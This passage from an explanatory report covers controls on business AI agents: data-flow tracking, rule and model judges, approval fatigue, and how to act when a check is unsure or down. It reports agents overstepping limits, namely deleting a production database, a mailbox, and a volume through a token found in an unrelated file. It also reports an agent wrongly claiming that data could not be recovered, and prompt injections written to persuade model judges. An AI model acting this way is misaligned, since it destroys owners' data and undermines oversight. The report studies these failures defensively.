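Limits and eligibility rules are less useful for preventing disclosure, because an agent can use the same tool to send a harmless summary or the whole customer list. Information-flow tracking attaches labels such as "sensitive" or "from an untrusted source" to data, and the labels stay attached when the agent copies or combines it.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with a coding agent that has access to a sensitive list of a company's servers:

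1. The agent uploads a status report to an outside website. The report contains nothing sensitive, so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies the server list into the report file. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report sensitive.
3. The agent repeats exactly the same upload command, and Tether denies it.

A rule based only on the command would give the same answer in steps 1 and 3. Tether can distinguish the two steps because it runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, traces which files and websites the command uses, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. When it can't determine whether data from one file influenced another, it assumes that it did. For example, if a script reads a sensitive file and then writes another, Tether labels the second file sensitive as well.

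In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could trace. It also blocked 2.3 percent of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0 percent in the other. These results leave out attacks that break no rule about data flow, and attacks that go through systems Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases. They are therefore weak evidence of how well Tether would protect a customer database.

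Researchers often compare newer systems with two designs from 2025. CaMeL plans the agent's steps before the agent reads any untrusted data, so planted text can't add a step, and it tracks how the agent may use each piece of data. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with which inputs, using rules that people write or that a model generates for each task. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it stopped every attack with some models but lowered task success by 3 to 32 percentage points. Progent's developers reported that model-generated rules cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and lowered task success by 3 percentage points.

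Other researchers got worse results with both. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on simulated banking tasks with their own model, it cut the attack success rate from 46.5 to 5.6 percent, but the agent completed 62.5 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 79.2 percent. Most of the remaining attacks succeeded in two tasks, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". That request didn't name an account, so rules generated from it couldn't limit where the money went. NOMOS blocked all payments to the attacker's account in both tasks. In the other task, where the genuine account number appeared only in the bill, it also refused the genuine payment.

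*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to discover what to act on as they go. Without a defense, four models completed 47 to 77 percent of the ordinary tasks. They completed 3 to 22 percent with Progent and none with CaMeL. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL for the test, which may partly explain its result, but a plan made in advance still seems a poor fit for these tasks.

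FORGE compares a coarse way of tracking data with a finer one on AgentDojo, an older benchmark of attacks on agents. The coarse rules come from an earlier design called FIDES and block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. FORGE's finer rules check individual inputs. For example, they still allow an email then if the recipient's address came from the user. In every row of the table, the software also reminded the agent of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

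| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| The reminder alone | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools from the request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FIDES rules | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's finer rules | 62.5% | 0.2% |

The finer rules stopped as many attacks and preserved far more legitimate work, but they still disrupted a considerable amount of it. Out of 485 runs without an attack, they refused at least one action in 151, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151.

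This kind of rule would struggle with the running example. The manager never typed the IDs of the 4,000 contacts, so they all come from query results, as would any ID an attacker wanted deleted. FORGE handles simpler requests of this sort. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, a rule works out from the file listing which file that is and allows only that deletion. This needed a second rule, because an agent that listed the files again after the deletion would find a new largest file and could delete that too. For the manager's request, the rule would have to work out which contacts are duplicates, so someone would need to define a duplicate in advance.

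NOMOS has the same difficulty. Its rules lowered the completion rate of ordinary tasks by up to 76 percentage points in the parts of AgentDojo where those tasks involve targets that the agent finds by reading.

### Using a model only to extract facts

Zhang and colleagues' system, ActGov, uses both a model and fixed rules to judge a proposed action. The model answers narrow questions about the action, such as whether an email address came from an untrusted source, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. The rules then determine the decision.

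In the running example, the question could be whether the contact the agent is trying to delete is the same person as another contact in the database. A rule would allow the deletion if the model answered yes, deny it if the model answered no, and hold it for the manager if the model answered that the records were unclear. The model could consider the Garcias' job titles, but nothing in the records could make it skip the question or change the rule. A wrong answer could still cause the rule to allow a deletion that it should have denied.

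Zhang and colleagues also used a model to draft the rules. GPT-5.5 revised them over ten rounds in response to ordinary tasks they had blocked and attacks they had missed. After each change, a program searched for any combination of facts in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement, and people reviewed the result.

The resulting rules stopped every attack on AgentDojo and let at most 0.7 percent of attacks succeed on AgentDyn. The table shows the rules' drawbacks for DeepSeek-v4-pro, the most capable of the four models when run without a defense.

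| Ordinary tasks completed by DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87.8% | 76.7% |
| Rules developed on the same benchmark | 75.5% | 60.0% |
| Rules developed on the other benchmark | 22.4% | 10.0% |

Without a defense, 6.1 percent of attacks on this model succeeded on AgentDojo and 8.6 percent on AgentDyn. So the rules removed a fairly small risk, although one successful attack could expose an entire customer list. The rules also made the agent fail about one more task in every six to eight.

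The last row is more worrying for a business because, on unfamiliar tasks, the rules stopped every attack but also most of the work. A company that developed its rules on sales tasks will probably find that they block legitimate work when the finance department starts using the same agents. The results in the middle row are probably too favorable as well. Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark by task-attack pair, so the same task could appear both while they developed the rules and in the test.

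Which model drafts the rules also matters. In a version without human review, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 53.3 percent of the AgentDyn tasks under rules it had drafted itself, but only 31.7 and 28.3 percent under rules drafted by two other models.

### A model as the judge

Yu and colleagues also compared their hand-written rules with a model's judgments. They sampled 160 changes from their airline and retail tests, 60 that the rules had classed as violations and 100 that they had classed as acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each change after reading the conversation up to that point. With the full policy, it agreed with the rules in 50 percent of cases, no better than chance. With only the clauses that the rules covered, it agreed in 82 of 159 cases. Yu and colleagues checked the 77 disagreements against the recorded conversations and data.

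| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong about a fact that the records settle | 30 |
| The policy's confirmation clause supports more than one reading | 43 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The model raised false alarms and also missed real errors. For example, it objected to seven cabin changes because some of the flights might already have departed, though none had. It also rejected four cancellations under a 24-hour rule, even though the customers had booked only 23 hours earlier. Its misses included six changes with miscalculated baggage charges. Fixed rules can easily check dates and sums like these, as long as someone writes the rules correctly.

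The model did better where nobody had written a rule. Given the full policy, it flagged 14 more changes that broke clauses the rules didn't cover. In one, the agent had changed a trip's origin or destination, and in another it hadn't recalculated the price. Yu and colleagues accept these as gaps in their rules. They also found the three violations that the rules missed because the model's verdicts differed from the rules', and they then added two rules to catch them.

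The audit doesn't give overall rates of missed violations and false alarms for the model, because 43 of the disagreements depend on how one reads the policy. The sample also contains far more violations than most companies would see. The audit tested one model, which is no longer among the strongest. The researchers work for a company and were evaluating their own rule system. The audit is good evidence that a general-purpose model can misjudge simple facts, but it doesn't show how well a current model would do with a carefully tested prompt.

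A model also takes longer than fixed rules. In PolicyGuard, an earlier system, a model reads the whole conversation before every change. Yu and colleagues' rebuilt version of it made simulated airline conversations 74 percent longer on average. NOMOS decides in microseconds and FORGE in under a millisecond. A model that took two seconds per decision would miss Copilot Studio's one-second deadline.

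Replacing the model that judges actions can also change the verdicts. PolicyGuard's developers reported worse results after a model swap, according to Yu and colleagues. A company that uses a model as a judge would therefore need to repeat its tests after every model update.

Attackers adapt to either kind of judge. A model reads much of the same material as the agent, so an attacker can plant text meant to persuade both and keep rewording it until it works. Persuasion doesn't work on fixed rules, but an attacker can look for a harmful action they allow. In the banking tests, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs, planted instructions led the agent to pay someone the customer had paid before, which the policy permitted.

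### Testing both on the same actions

Those eight payments and most of the 4,000 deletions have something in common: the policy permits them, and they are still wrong. Most of the tests above count either broken rules or successful attacks, so they can't show which kind of judge is better at catching permitted mistakes. That is where a model should have its biggest advantage. A fairer comparison would use the same recorded business actions for both:

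1. Have agents do realistic jobs in a copy of a company's applications, and record each proposed action with its conversation, records and history.
2. Have people who know the business label each action as forbidden, permitted and correct, or permitted but mistaken.
3. Give one team half of the recordings and the company's written policy to develop rules, and give another team the same material to develop instructions for a model.
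4. Have both judge the other half with identical information.
5. Report missed harm and false alarms separately for each label, along with time and cost.

In step 4, it is important to give the model and the rules the same information. If the model had the conversation and the rules had only the tool call, the test would mostly measure how much the conversation helps.

Step 5 matters because a single accuracy figure could mislead a buyer. Suppose 3,500 of the agent's 4,000 deletions are mistaken and 500 are correct, mixed evenly, and a model judge is wrong 5 percent of the time in each group.

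| Judge | Mistaken deletions allowed, out of 3,500 | Correct deletions blocked, out of 500 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 per hour | About 88 | About 488 | About 86% |
| Model | 175 | 25 | 95% |

The model is more accurate and blocks far fewer correct deletions, but it lets the agent delete twice as many live customers as a rule that doesn't check for duplicates. If the company applied the limit to the deletions the model allowed, the agent could delete at most 100 contacts in an hour, of which only about 27 would be live customers.

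## What to do when the check is unsure or silent

Any judge will sometimes be unsure. If two contacts named Maria Garcia share a sales@ address and neither record has a job title, the judge can't tell from the database whether they are the same person. The judge may also crash or miss its deadline and give no answer. The company has to decide in advance what happens to the deletion in each case.

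When the check gives no clear answer about a deletion, the system can allow it and record it for later review, hold it until a person decides, or refuse it. Allowing it keeps the agent working, but someone has to find and repair the mistakes. Holding it takes up a reviewer's time while the agent waits. Refusing it prevents the harm but also stops legitimate work, which is most of what agents do.

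Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a model, instead of the user, judges the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic wants to keep work moving, so when the model refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. The agent can therefore usually recover from a mistaken refusal with one retry.

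Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, prefer to stop the agent when the check is unsure. Their software runs agents on a user's own machine and is meant to "fail closed when authority is ambiguous". It refuses malformed calls and calls to unknown tools. However, the published procedure is looser than the principle, because a call goes ahead if no rule matches it and nobody has marked the tool as needing confirmation. The paper presents a design without measurements, so it's unclear how much work the software would interrupt.

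Both approaches depend on the check flagging when it is unsure. Yan (2026) built a proxy in which a model sorts tools by consequence, such as deleting or spending, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In a simulation, rules that banned one kind of action missed 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped. Asking a person whenever the model had low confidence raised needless interruptions from 4 to 7 percent but cut misses only to 11 percent, because the model was confident about most of them.

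### Five harmful actions in 50,000

Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any detector:

- Harmful actions flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- Harmless actions flagged: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- Total alarms: about 505, of which 0.9 percent are real

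Fewer than one alarm in 100 is for a harmful action, because harmful actions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them even when the detector flags only 1 percent of legitimate actions. If the company refuses everything the detector flags, it blocks 500 legitimate actions a day to stop about five harmful ones. If it holds flagged actions for review instead, a reviewer who spends half a minute on each will need more than four hours a day.

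Now suppose the company checks only actions that it can't undo. There are 2,000 of these a day, including four of the five harmful actions. The detector raises about 24 alarms, of which roughly one in six is real, and the reviewer gets through them in 12 minutes. The fifth harmful action goes unchecked, so someone has to notice it and undo it.

The table adds a detector with error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode.

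| Error rates | Actions checked | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | All 50,000 | 505 | 0.9% |
| Invented | The 2,000 irreversible ones | 24 | 16% |
| Anthropic's | All 50,000 | 204 | 2% |
| Anthropic's | The 2,000 irreversible ones | 11 | 29% |

Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It missed 17 percent of the dangerous actions in another set, but that set had only 52 cases, all from coding. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It could easily make the same mistake with the manager's request to remove duplicates.

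Checking fewer actions always reduces the number of alarms, but each alarm is more likely to be real only if the harm is concentrated in the actions still being checked. If the five harmful actions were spread evenly over all 50,000, a harmful action would appear among the irreversible ones only once every five days. The reviewer would still get only about 20 alarms a day, but again fewer than one in 100 would be real.

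### How carefully people review approval requests

A hold protects the company only if the reviewer notices the harmful request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether reviewers do. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

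The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on a practice project, where they had less to lose than on their own code. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default.

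Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Yan's study involved everyday tasks instead of code. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action individually let through 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the request. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

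Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for deletion, spending, sending and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable, because these participants saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts alone don't make people more careful.

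*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each received 12 approval requests, half of them harmful, in one of four formats that gave different information. Volunteers approved 55 percent of the harmful requests when they saw a plain prompt, but only 24 percent when the request stated the consequences and the evidence for them.

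| Study and format | Reviewers | Requests each | Harmful or unrequested actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 | Varied, with one dangerous | 14% |
| Yan, every action | 34 | 18, with 7 unrequested | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 | 12, with 6 harmful | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences stated | 20 | 12, with 6 harmful | 76% |

The people who did best had short sessions in which harmful requests were common. A company's reviewers will have neither advantage, so their results may be closer to Anthropic's. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that a check that escalates 500 actions a day can do worse than one that escalates five. Its results come from modeling, not from a study of reviewers.

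Many users have stopped reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. The agent had automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31 (some reports fit both groups). But automatic approval isn't always neglect. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt agents more often. That may work when someone is watching a coding task, but not when the manager has left a cleanup running.

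### Why the default depends on undo

The best response to a doubtful action depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose one in 100 flagged actions is harmful and reviewing a request costs $1. If the agent wants to delete a contact, restoring a wrongly deleted one would cost $20, and refusing a correct deletion would cost $2 because someone has to do it by hand. If the agent wants to email an attachment to an outside address, a leaked customer list would cost $50,000, and refusing a legitimate email would cost $200 in delayed business.

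The expected costs for each flagged action are then:

- *allow = chance of harm × cost of harm*
- *hold = cost of review + chance of harm × share of harmful requests approved × cost of harm*
- *refuse = chance that the action is legitimate × cost of refusing it*

| Response | Deleting a contact | Emailing an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and record | $0.20 | $500 |
| Hold, with a reviewer who catches three in four | $1.05 | $126 |
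| Hold, with a reviewer who catches one in seven | $1.17 | $430 |
| Refuse | $1.98 | $198 |

Allowing is the cheapest response for the contact and the most expensive for the email. For the email, a careful reviewer makes holding the best choice, but with an inattentive one the company would do better to refuse. A company therefore can't choose sensibly between holding and refusing until it knows how well its reviewers perform. (The calculation leaves out legitimate requests that a reviewer rejects by mistake.)

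Mistaken deletions are easy to undo only if someone finds them while the contacts are still in the Recycle Bin. They are also harder to undo in bulk, since restoring 4,000 contacts creates duplicates and broken links that restoring one does not. A sensible policy would let the agent in the running example delete a few doubtful contacts, then hold the rest as one batch.

### What an approval request should show

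The batch would also give the manager a better decision to make. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections must be about taste, but people evidently read plans more closely than requests for individual actions.

A plain prompt for the first deletion might show the deletion tool's name, a contact ID and two buttons. A useful request would cover all 4,000 deletions.

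| Part of the request | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | The manager's own words, asking the agent to remove duplicate contacts |
| The records affected | 4,000 contacts, including 3,000 with an open opportunity or recent emails |
| The change | Salesforce will delete these contacts; it will not merge them with others |
| The reason | Each contact beside the record it supposedly duplicates, with the matching fields marked |
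| Whether it can be undone | Yes, from the Recycle Bin for up to 15 days, but links that colleagues replace in the meantime won't return |

The reason is the most useful part here, because the manager could open a few pairs and see that they are different people. The reason should come from the records, not from the agent's explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, and the part about undoing the change follows that suggestion.

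Hossain and colleagues give an example in which the history matters most. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send it. A plain permission prompt looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The researchers' format quotes the user's restriction, names the file and recipient, and states that the file was built from raw invoice rows. Reviewers can open the log entries that support that statement.

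Most of the improvement in their study came simply from giving reviewers the facts. A chronological log of the same facts cut approvals of harmful requests from 55 to 32.5 percent. Organizing the facts around the consequence cut approvals to 24 percent, but the further gain could be chance. Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the consequence format, compared with 16 for the plain prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the consequence format worked no better than the log.

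An approval should apply only to the records in the request. If the agent adds 50 contacts after the manager approves the list, the enforcement point should request approval again. It should also recheck the list if the manager approves it hours after the request, because a colleague may have started a sale with one of the contacts in the meantime.

The manager is the right reviewer for a mistake about duplicates, because the security team doesn't know the customers. But if the company suspects a stolen session or a dishonest employee, the request has to go to someone else.

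### When the check does not answer

When the check is silent, the company learns nothing about the individual action. If the decision service is down for an hour, about 2,080 of the day's 50,000 actions go unjudged, and on average 0.2 of those are harmful. Failing closed would stop all 2,080. Failing open looks reasonable on these numbers, and Copilot Studio does so by default when a verdict takes longer than a second.

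The average leaves out two problems. Agents often make mistakes in runs, so an outage that coincides with the manager's cleanup could let through thousands of harmful deletions. An attacker may also be able to silence the check, for example by flooding the decision service with requests just before sending out the customer list. A check that fails open would then let the attacker send the list.

The company can divide actions by reversibility here too, failing closed only for irreversible ones. The hour's outage then stops about 83 actions and lets the other 2,000 continue. The enforcement point needs its own list of irreversible tools, because it can't get one from the decision service during the outage. It should also enforce a simple limit that works without the service, such as 100 deletions an hour. It should mark every unchecked action in the log so that the service can check it later,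 while there is still time to undo it.

The 83 actions could wait for a person instead of failing. That may be worthwhile for a payment due the same day, but reviewers who usually rely on the check's explanation would have to decide without it. A hold can also go unanswered, especially at night, so it needs a deadline and a default if nobody responds by then. For an irreversible action, the default should be refusal.

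Hossain and colleagues measured roughly how much failing closed interferes with harmless tasks. Their monitor returns "unknown" when it lacks the records to judge an action, and the software blocked these actions along with the violations. One small model completed 87 percent of harmless tasks without the monitor and 83 percent with it. Completion fell to 77 percent when the researchers withheld some of the records. They suggest sending unknowns to a reviewer with a note of what is missing.

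### What companies do now

The best-known figures on current practice come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), the press release, reports what happens when an agent exceeds its scope:

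| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A person has to approve the action | 38% |
| The company logs the action | 24% |
| The company blocks the action automatically | 11% |
| Not reported | 27% |

The press release only paraphrases the question, so respondents may have pictured different situations, from an agent that requests a forbidden tool to one that uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. Logging may be enough when an agent changes a phone number but not when it leaks a customer list. The release doesn't break down the answers by whether the action could be undone, so they can't show whether the companies chose well.

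The answers describe what respondents believe their companies do, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the same survey, 68 percent were confident that they had good visibility of their agents, but 82 percent had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. An approval rule has no effect on an agent that nobody has connected to it. Logging also depends on someone reading the log, and Simko (2026) reports in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article on Token Security's site, that only 16 percent monitor their agents continuously in real time.

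### Data that would settle the dispute

None of these studies compares the responses in a working business, but companies could collect much of the missing data with products they already have. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* describes one such product, which can allow, hold or block an action. Its policies start in a mode that only raises alerts, and a company could measure its own false-alarm rate for each kind of action by leaving them in that mode for a few weeks.

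A fair comparison would need more:

1. For doubtful actions that the company can undo, assign teams at random either to allow and record them or to hold them.
2. Record how long each hold lasts, what the reviewer decides and whether anyone later reverses the action.
3. Add harmless test requests that look dangerous, at a rate of perhaps one in 200, and count how many the reviewers reject.
4. Count the checks that get no answer, what the enforcement point did each time and what harm followed.
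5. Compare the total cost of repairs with the total cost of delays and abandoned work.

Allowing and recording reversible actions is the better policy if teams find nearly all the mistakes in time and repair them for less than holding the actions would cost. The case for stopping the actions is much stronger if many supposedly reversible mistakes turn out to be permanent because nobody noticed them or the undo was incomplete.

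Step 4 would take one company too long to complete alone. If the invented company failed open during one hour-long outage a month, it would let through only two or three harmful actions a year. Companies or their vendors would have to pool their records to learn whether failing closed prevents enough harm to justify the work it stops.

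## Which protections would have met the recorded incidents

Companies rarely publish how their checks performed, but some have described individual incidents in detail. Five incidents made public between July 2025 and July 2026 have first-hand accounts. Three are mistaken deletions, one is a theft of customer data with stolen tokens, and one is a post that a model published against instructions. In a few places the accounts describe a protection that worked, such as a rollback or a blocked connection. Almost any other claim about what would have worked is inference, because most of the accounts cover causes and repairs rather than protections the victims lacked.

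Two of the deletions happened on hosting services, which run customers' own programs and databases, rather than in SaaS applications. Agents hold credentials for both, but hosting services have no contact or opportunity records to check, so they have no equivalent of rules like Susich's flow.

### Three mistaken deletions

Replit is a service for building and hosting software with an agent's help. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. This was during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes first, according to screenshots that SFist (2025) described. The agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had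 deleted production data.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main mailbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The agent had performed well for weeks on a less important test mailbox, according to TechBriefly (2026), but in her main mailbox it started deleting emails without waiting for her approval. Yue described "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

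It's unclear how many emails Yue lost or whether she recovered any of them. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 were deleted, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says the agent "tried to delete" emails, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* calls the episode a near-miss.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how the company, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential that didn't match. It looked for another and found, in an unrelated file, a token for Railway, the company's hosting service. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took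 one request and nine seconds, and it also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars, so Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the lost data, according to Tom's Hardware.

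### Limits that only the model could enforce

All three owners thought they had set a limit. Lemkin and Yue had told their agents to ask before acting, and Crane's project included written rules that the agent later cited. No software enforced these limits, which were only text instructions to the model.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction when OpenClaw compressed the session. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, and she suspected that her large mailbox had reached that limit and triggered the compression. If she is right, a small test mailbox could not have exposed the problem, however many weeks she used it.

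A hook or gateway that held every deletion would probably have stopped OpenClaw, because compressing a conversation can't remove a rule stored outside it. This assumes that the agent's mail requests passed through the hook or gateway. If the agent connected with an access token, a read-only scope would also have been enough, and may have been simpler. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed to read her mail but not delete any.

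Narrower access would also have prevented the other two deletions, though this is also an inference. Replit reached the same conclusion and began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The Railway token could not have caused the deletion if it had worked only for web domains. Crane complains that every Railway token has full authority. That may be too strong, since a summary on daily.dev lists permissions by environment among Railway's existing safeguards. However, those permissions didn't restrict the token in the file.

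Crane concludes that enforcement has to happen in the service that carries out the action, because a model may not follow its instructions. Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a code sent by text message. Crane was an angry customer writing the day after the loss, not an independent investigator, but the facts of the case support the argument.

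The checks outside the service look weaker in the PocketOS case. The agent wrote the web request in a shell command, so a gateway for MCP calls would not have received it. A hook could have read the command, but would have blocked it only if it had a rule against Railway's deletion request or against any use of an unfamiliar token. Crane says Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. It is unclear why they didn't stop this one.

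Log monitoring couldn't have helped PocketOS, since even the fastest of the logs discussed earlier has a delay of minutes. Yue was watching the mailbox herself, so she saw the deletions without a log delay or detection software, but the agent kept deleting while she ran to the computer. The slow step was cutting the agent off. If it used a token, she might have stopped it sooner by revoking the token through her mail provider, though few people would think of that in the moment.

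### How much came back

Undo worked for Lemkin and, eventually, for Crane. Vanlightly writes on a technical blog that, in the Replit case, Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and ran the rollback. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback also reverses database changes, people's own edits and the agent's conversation, so it's closer to restoring a whole backup than to undoing one agent's changes.

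When PocketOS lost its data, Railway already had a suitable protection, a 48-hour delay before erasing any volume that a customer deleted through the web dashboard. Deletions through the API, which agents tend to use, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion within minutes.

Railway also had a warning. On its support forum, in a thread called *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted around April 13, about eleven days before Crane's. An employee replied that the programming interface performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". It isn't clear whether an agent deleted that volume, but the case suggests that a company should check whether its applications' recycle bins also cover deletions made through the programming interface.

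The agents' own explanations are poor evidence of what happened. Crane presents the agent's written "confession" as proof of which rules it broke, and the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model writes such text afterward, in reply to a question, and the text may be a plausible story rather than a record of the cause. The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered, and if he had believed it, he might have given up on recovering it.

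Public records can repeat this kind of error. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), parts of which are labeled "AI generated", describes the data loss as permanent.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites, and many of them had connected it to Salesforce. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which found that attackers entered the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, between March and June 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected the chatbot to its customers' applications. The attackers used the access of Drift's agent without involving the agent itself, so the incident did not result from a mistake by the agent.

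The thefts from Salesforce took place from August 8 through 18 and didn't stem from a flaw in Salesforce, according to Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

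Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually precise timeline of the attack on its own Salesforce data.

| Date in August 2025 (UTC) | What happened | Time since the first sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | The attacker signs in with Drift's credential and lists the types of records | None |
| 13th, 19:33 | The attacker runs a broad query on support cases, which returns a lot of data | 21 hours |
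| 14th | The attacker spends hours studying how the support team works and looks up the interface's limits | 1 to 2 days |
| 16th, 19:28 | The attacker counts the support cases | 3 days 21 hours |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | The attacker exports the text of the cases, then deletes the export job | 4 days 13 hours |
| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's tokens for Salesforce | More than 7 days |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | More than 10 days |

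The main export took just over three minutes, much too fast for a response based on logs. But the attacker had been active for four and a half days by then. Even Salesforce's hourly log files, which usually appear after three to six hours, would have shown the first sign-in about 15 hours before the first large query. Judging from Cloudflare's timeline, log monitoring could probably have prevented most of this theft. Cloudflare instead learned of it from its vendors, six days after the export.

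A monitoring tool could have flagged the sign-in with a fixed rule that compared each connection with Drift's published list of network addresses, without having to learn what Drift normally does. Salesloft later told customers that Drift's traffic should come only from those addresses and that a successful connection from anywhere else was suspect.

Salesforce can also use such a list to refuse connections, and Okta had set this up. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that attackers tried to reach the company's Salesforce data with a stolen Drift token and failed because they were connecting from an unauthorized address. Okta found the attempts in its own logs and matched them with indicators that Google had published. Okta sells identity products and benefits from this story, but it credits a Salesforce setting. This is the strongest evidence here for a check inside the application,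 because it is the only one of the five cases in which the same attack was tried on companies with and without a particular protection.

To use this setting, Okta had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses, and it says many SaaS vendors don't offer such restrictions. It also recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key that only the client holds, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Both measures work best against an attacker who uses the token from another system. These attackers had been inside Drift's own cloud systems, and requests sent from there might have come from an approved address, though this is also an inference.

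A security service that the agent's platform consults would have received nothing, because the attackers didn't use the agent. The attackers would also have bypassed a company's gateway, unless Salesforce accepted connections only from that gateway. Transaction Security Policies cover bulk downloads, so one set to block large downloads might have stopped the export. But the attackers had looked up the interface's limits and could have split the export into smaller downloads.

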